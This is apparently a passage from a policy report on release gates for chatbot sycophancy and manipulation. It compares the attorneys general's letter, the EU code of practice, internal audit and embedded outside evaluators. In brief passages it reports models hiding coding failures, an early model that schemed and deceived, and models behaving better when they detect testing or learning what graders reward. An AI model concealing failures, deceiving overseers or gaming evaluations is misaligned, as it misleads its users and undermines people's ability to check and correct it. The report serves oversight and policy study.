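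Press coverage doesn't establish how large the decline was. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a headline from the technology site The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, and notes that the headline gives no point of comparison. The starting rate also matters, since a rise from 1% to 2% of tasks and one from 20% to 40% are both a doubling, but the second would affect a programmer who relies on the model far more.

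OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that it says substantially reduce the omissions. It had tried a similar quick fix on HH's second day, when it changed the system prompt before withdrawing the model. Such instructions change the model's behavior in one product but leave the tendency in the model, so a company that builds its own software on GPT-6.2 Astra would need to write similar ones.

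There is a fair argument for this approach. The omissions seem to matter most in long coding tasks, many of which happen in Codex, and retraining could have taken weeks and caused a new fault. OpenAI also disclosed the decline on launch day. But a patch is a good substitute for a block only if someone tests the patched product against the same standard as the model. OpenAI's claim of a substantial reduction does not establish whether the result was better or worse than GPT-6 Astra's.

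OpenAI handled at least one bad result differently. Mowshowitz, reviewing the system card, notes that when tests showed the new models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, OpenAI adjusted what the models would refuse, which partly mitigated the problem. The unchanged alignment scores reassured him less than they did OpenAI. He thinks tests become more misleading as models improve, so a model that only matches its predecessor's scores is probably less aligned. His worry has some support, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. The fall in improper actions could partly reflect better behavior in tests than in use.

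User opinion counted for less in this launch than it had with HH. When Altman announced the models, he admitted that OpenAI had more work to do on making them "nice to work with" and said that upcoming releases would prioritize this. Mowshowitz found that most of the feedback on Astra was negative. OpenAI has now released one model that people liked too much and another that it knew they might not enjoy. Both had strong results on what the company most wanted at the time, which was engagement in April 2025 and capability at professional work in November 2026. Altman's promise to make later models more pleasant will bring back the problem from 2025, since users' ratings are the obvious way to measure pleasantness.

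### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic had a comparable case in May 2025, the month OpenAI made its promises. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that month, it gave an early version to Apollo Research, the outside testing group. Apollo advised against deploying this version, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. It did not release that version and said later training had largely fixed the problem.

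Apollo, an outside reviewer, objected strongly, and Anthropic didn't ship the model in that state. But Apollo was testing an unfinished version, so Anthropic could act on the objection without canceling anything. Objections raised during training are easier to act on than objections from reviewers who see only the final candidate, as HH's reviewers did. Apollo had no veto, and Anthropic decided that the finished model no longer had the fault.

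Anthropic also tests for the kind of harm that HH caused. Its early 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists evaluations of user wellbeing, honesty and alignment alongside the tests for dangerous capabilities. Neither Anthropic nor Google has described a launch that such wellbeing tests stopped or delayed. That could be because no candidate has failed badly enough, because the companies fix such problems during training, or because a failure doesn't block a launch. The public documents don't show which.

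Both companies have restricted access to models because of what the models can do. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a consultancy's analysis, reports that Anthropic reserves the full hacking ability of its Mythos models for a vetted program called Project Glasswing, and that Google offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber only to approved security specialists. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra only to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

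These limited releases are a useful compromise between launching a model and blocking it, but they would need changing to work for sycophancy. Vetting keeps a hacking tool away from people who would use it against others, whereas a flattering model puts the user at risk, and that user may be eager to have it. When OpenAI limited GPT-4o to paying subscribers in August 2025, anyone attached enough to the model to pay could still use it.

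## Proposals to make sycophancy and manipulation tests block a launch

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over honesty and unauthorized actions, but no developer has described holding back a chatbot because it flattered people. State attorneys general, the experts who drafted a European code of practice, audit specialists and former OpenAI staff have all proposed changes that could make such a decision more likely. Most would give someone more information about a model, but few would let anyone stop its release.

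### What a working gate needs

A release gate is a check that a model must pass before it reaches users. A rule that only requires testing for sycophancy would create a tracking test, which a model could fail and still launch. To stop an update like HH, a company would have to settle six things before seeing any A/B results.

A test that can block a launch would first have to define the behavior narrowly enough for two people to recognize it. "Rates a plan more highly when the user wrote it than when a stranger did" is easier to apply than "too warm," which would also flag a model that comforts a widow.

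Engineers could also turn that definition into a test. They could show the model 2,000 business plans, essays and personal decisions, each presented once as the user's own and once as someone else's, and count how often the user's version gets a clearly better verdict. This gives graders something to compare praise with, which most tests of enthusiasm lack. A model that overpraised everyone's work equally would still pass, so the company would also need human ratings of a sample. It would need a separate test for emotional reliance, using long conversations.

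The threshold should make uncertainty count against the launch. Suppose the company must be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 6%. A candidate that fails 5% of 2,000 prompts has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.5 points. Adding 1.645 standard errors, the usual margin for one-sided 95% confidence, gives 5.8%, so the candidate passes. With only 200 prompts, the same 5% failure rate would give 7.5%, and the candidate would fail unless a larger test brought that figure below 6%. A second limit, measured against the best earlier version, would catch a gradual rise in failures across versions.

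Someone has to be responsible for blocking launches that fail these tests, and that person's targets can't depend on growth. The head of ChatGPT, who announced the push for growth in October 2025, would be the wrong choice. The person responsible would need to know about every update, including changes to the system prompt. Reviewers should also be able to send that person a written objection that holds the launch until it is answered, because a test can only catch faults someone anticipated.

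A chief executive will probably keep the power to overrule the owner, and sometimes should use it. An update that fixes a serious security hole may be worth releasing even if it flatters people slightly more. But the executive should have to sign a short record and send it to a board committee. The record should include the test score, the objections, the reason for going ahead and a date to review the decision. Such a record would have shown who approved HH, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

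After release, staff should measure the same behavior in real conversations and compare the result with the pre-launch score. If the live rate is twice what the test predicted, they should fix the test before the next update. The company should also decide in advance what rate would make it withdraw the model and which earlier version it would restore.

### The attorneys general's letter

The most direct demand for such tests came from a group of state attorneys general (2025), who wrote to 13 companies on December 9, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They asked the companies to run "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" before release to ensure that models do not produce potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. They also asked them to publish the results before rollouts, recall products whose dangerous outputs they could not stop, and let academics and civil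 society groups test systems before release and publish their findings without the company's permission.

They named no test or threshold. The word "reasonable" leaves each company to decide how much sycophancy is acceptable. Without that word, a duty to ensure that a model never flatters anyone harmfully would block every chatbot on the market. Even GPT-5 still gave some sycophantic replies in OpenAI's tests.

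The attorneys general asked companies to separate "revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" but did not explain how. Under a strict reading, Altman could not approve a launch, since a chief executive is responsible for both. Under a loose reading, a company could comply by discussing safety and growth in different meetings. In the next item, the attorneys general asked for named executives to take responsibility for sycophancy problems and for product releases, which would allow one person to hold both jobs. That item would still help by tying staff and leaders' performance metrics to safety outcomes, "instead of just user growth or revenue".

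The letter gives nobody a veto. Gizmodo pointed out that such joint letters have no legal force and mainly put companies on notice and strengthen a later lawsuit. The attorneys general did argue that sycophantic outputs may already break state laws on defective products and deceptive practices, and they asked the companies to commit to the changes by January 16, 2026. States have since increased the pressure on OpenAI, with 42 issuing a subpoena in June and eight suing in October. A lawsuit can punish a bad launch and make another less likely, but it comes after the harm.

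Some former employees have also focused on disclosure. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, argued in the New York Times in October 2025 that the public needed more than the company's word that it had dealt with users' mental health problems. He wanted OpenAI to publish its figures regularly. These figures would let outsiders notice a version like GG, which flattered people for weeks, but they would not stop a launch either.

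### The European code

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the closest thing to a launch gate already in use. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says signatories must always assess the same four risks that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers, including harmful manipulation.

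For each of these risks, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares these estimates with criteria it has already written down and justified, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add protections and reassess the model, or keep it off the market.

The criteria for the four listed risks must include measurable tiers, with at least one that the model has not reached. The company defines the tiers by what a model can do, and may also consider what it tends to do (its propensities). For other risks, it may use a different kind of criterion if tiers don't fit. OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulation, which seems to conflict with this requirement. But it published only a summary, and the full version that it gives the EU's AI Office may contain them.

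A routine chatbot update could fall under the code. If a company has good reason to think its earlier safety justification no longer holds, it has to repeat the assessment before releasing the change. One of the code's examples is further training that materially alters a model's propensities, which fairly describes HH. But the assessment covers only systemic, or large-scale, risks. The company might treat a chatbot's flattery as manipulation, or list its effect on mental health as a further risk to public health. If it does neither, the code does not require it to assess the update before release.

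Signatories also have to justify their decision to go ahead in a report to the AI Office. The report must describe how they made the decision, what would undermine the justification, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. This is close to the override record that HH lacked. The AI Office receives the report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later in some cases, and does not approve the launch. The AI Act separately lets the European Commission reverse a launch by demanding that a company restrict or withdraw the model.

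Under the structure the code recommends, the executive who monitors the risks may not also run research or product development. But the executives who run those departments manage the risks day to day, and the code doesn't require the monitoring executive's consent to a release. A company could follow the recommended structure in full and still let the head of product overrule the monitoring executive.

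### Internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes separating roles under the three lines model, which many banks and listed companies already use. The first line is the staff who build and run the product. The second is the risk specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board.

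An auditor would check whether reviewers had objected, who read the objections, and whether the person who went ahead with the launch had the authority to do so. The auditor would not decide whether HH flattered people too much. In April 2025 OpenAI had product managers and behavior reviewers, but no published account mentions anyone whose job was to check how the product managers treated the reviewers.

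Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of a model's behavior, of the systems around it, and of the company's decision-making. Audits of a model go out of date quickly, need scarce experts and directly delay releases. Audits of decision-making, which would cover release gates and override controls, cost less, stay valid longer and add little delay. They found little evidence that outside checks on AI companies currently cover decision-making.

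That makes decision-making audits a good fit for chatbot updates, which are too frequent for auditors to inspect one by one. Once a year, an auditor could pick ten updates at random and check that each file contains a test result, a signature and an answer to every objection. If a company had skipped these steps in a fifth of its updates, a sample of ten would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

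Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognize a bad practice. The proposals mainly address catastrophic risks, so a board would have to add personality updates to the audit plan. Auditors can't veto a launch, so their findings matter more at a company like OpenAI, where a board committee can halt a release, than at one where the board only hears about launches.

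### Outside assessors

In a survey of experts reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would reduce systemic risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. These are opinions about what would work, and few people had tried such audits.

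In an early example of non-binding review, METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. OpenAI carried out eight of METR's 17 recommendations, including five of the six marked as highly urgent.

In fall 2026, outside assessors started working inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and argued that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

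METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help competitors. As a result, readers often can't check the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on November 16. Altman had promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of this promise, and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found them unacceptable. The first assessments cover models during training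 and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that tests of the finished model come too late, because a model that works against its developer can do damage before release. Flattery harms people mainly once the public is using the model, so a check just before launch is more useful for catching it.

Transluce's work comes closest to a sycophancy test that can block a launch. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game a training score. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it could not warn the public about a manipulative model it found before launch. But its complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and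 Security Committee, which can halt a release.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. The warning about HH reportedly appeared in that Slack, so assessors working under these terms in April 2025 could easily have missed it. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programs, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

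Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that these programs "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on real decisions. None of the published terms requires OpenAI or Anthropic to delay a launch if an assessor objects.

The table compares the proposals with the six parts of a gate.

| Part of a gate | Attorneys general's letter | European code | Internal audit | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
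|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Sycophantic and delusional outputs | Harmful manipulation, plus risks the company adds | Whatever the audit plan covers | Alignment, including deception and manipulation |
| Test | The company chooses | The company chooses, but it must be state of the art | Auditors check the company's tests | Assessors review OpenAI's tests and run some of their own |
| Threshold | None | The company sets it in advance | None | None |
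| Owner independent of growth | Asked for, without details | An independent monitor who need not consent | Auditors report to the board | Outsiders with limited access |
| Override record | Not mentioned | Reasons for release go to the AI Office | Auditors can check it | Not mentioned |
| Checks after release | Public incident log and recalls | Monitoring and incident reports | Auditors can check them | Outside the first phase |
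| Veto for anyone new | No | No | No | No |

### Objections and replies

One objection is that developers will train models to pass any test they publish. This has partly happened, since OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5. The usual answer is to publish the method and the results but keep the prompts secret and replace them often. If training cuts failures from 14% to 4% on familiar prompts but only to 11% on new ones, the model has mostly learned the test. The European code similarly bars companies from training on outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission. Secret prompts don't help if the model has learned what the grader rewards or recognizes that it is being tested, so the launch gate would still need human reviewers and a sample of live replies.

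Critics can also fairly call any threshold arbitrary. Nobody can show that a model with a 5.9% failure rate is safe and one with 6.1% is not. A company can avoid a single cutoff by setting two limits, passing every model below 4%, blocking every model above 8% and asking the gate's owner to decide on those in between. Fixing even an arbitrary number in advance helps because executives can't move it after they see a good A/B result. The number also has to be strict. xAI's limit on lying was loose enough for Grok 4.1 to pass. Outsiders should therefore be able to read both the threshold and the justification for it.

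OpenAI has already treated models as having crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It could treat sycophancy the same way.

The objection about personal freedom is stronger for some behaviors than others. Adults shouldn't need a company's permission to use a cheerful chatbot, but the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not seem to notice the flattery, so they could hardly have chosen it knowingly. A gate on the default model would also leave people free to ask for praise, as OpenAI's Model Spec allows. The attorneys general went further, calling sycophantic outputs dark patterns (designs that trick users) and including anthropomorphic replies, in which a chatbot presents itself as human, in their definition of delusional output. A gate that used this definition could block a role-playing character that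 adults knowingly choose. The objection succeeds against that gate, but not against one that tests what a model tells people about their plans, beliefs and relationships.

The worry about competitors is the hardest to answer. Testing need not take long. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by the blogger miclchen, lists outside reviews that lasted eight days for GPT-5.5 and about a week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a sycophancy test could run at the same time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a week's delay would take up about 6% of that cycle. The delay is longer when a model fails and engineers need weeks to retrain it. If users meanwhile move to a rival that flatters them more, blocking the launch has hurt the company without protecting anyone. Turley's complaint that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting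 with users suggests that companies take this risk seriously.

A rule that covers every major developer would remove most of that disadvantage. The attorneys general wrote to 13 companies at once, and the European code is open to all of them, but companies can ignore the letter and don't have to sign the code. Until a common rule exists, a company with a strict gate takes a commercial risk. The gate would still leave many users better off, because not everyone kept on the older model would leave for a more flattering one.

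OpenAI objects that monitoring after release handles many manipulation risks better than testing before release. That argument is weak when the chatbot itself influences the user. To monitor that kind of manipulation, OpenAI needs a classifier that can recognize it in a conversation, and it can run the same classifier before launch on a candidate model's replies to stored conversations, much as it did to forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its policies.

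A replay can miss rare faults. If a candidate model manipulates users in one conversation in 10,000, a replay of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten cases. If the rate is one in a million, the replay would have only about a 10% chance of containing any. The company would have to find such cases after release, and could limit the harm by releasing the model to a small share of users first.

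Monitoring also needs a rule for when to act. OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails in March 2025, but the company still released HH the next month.
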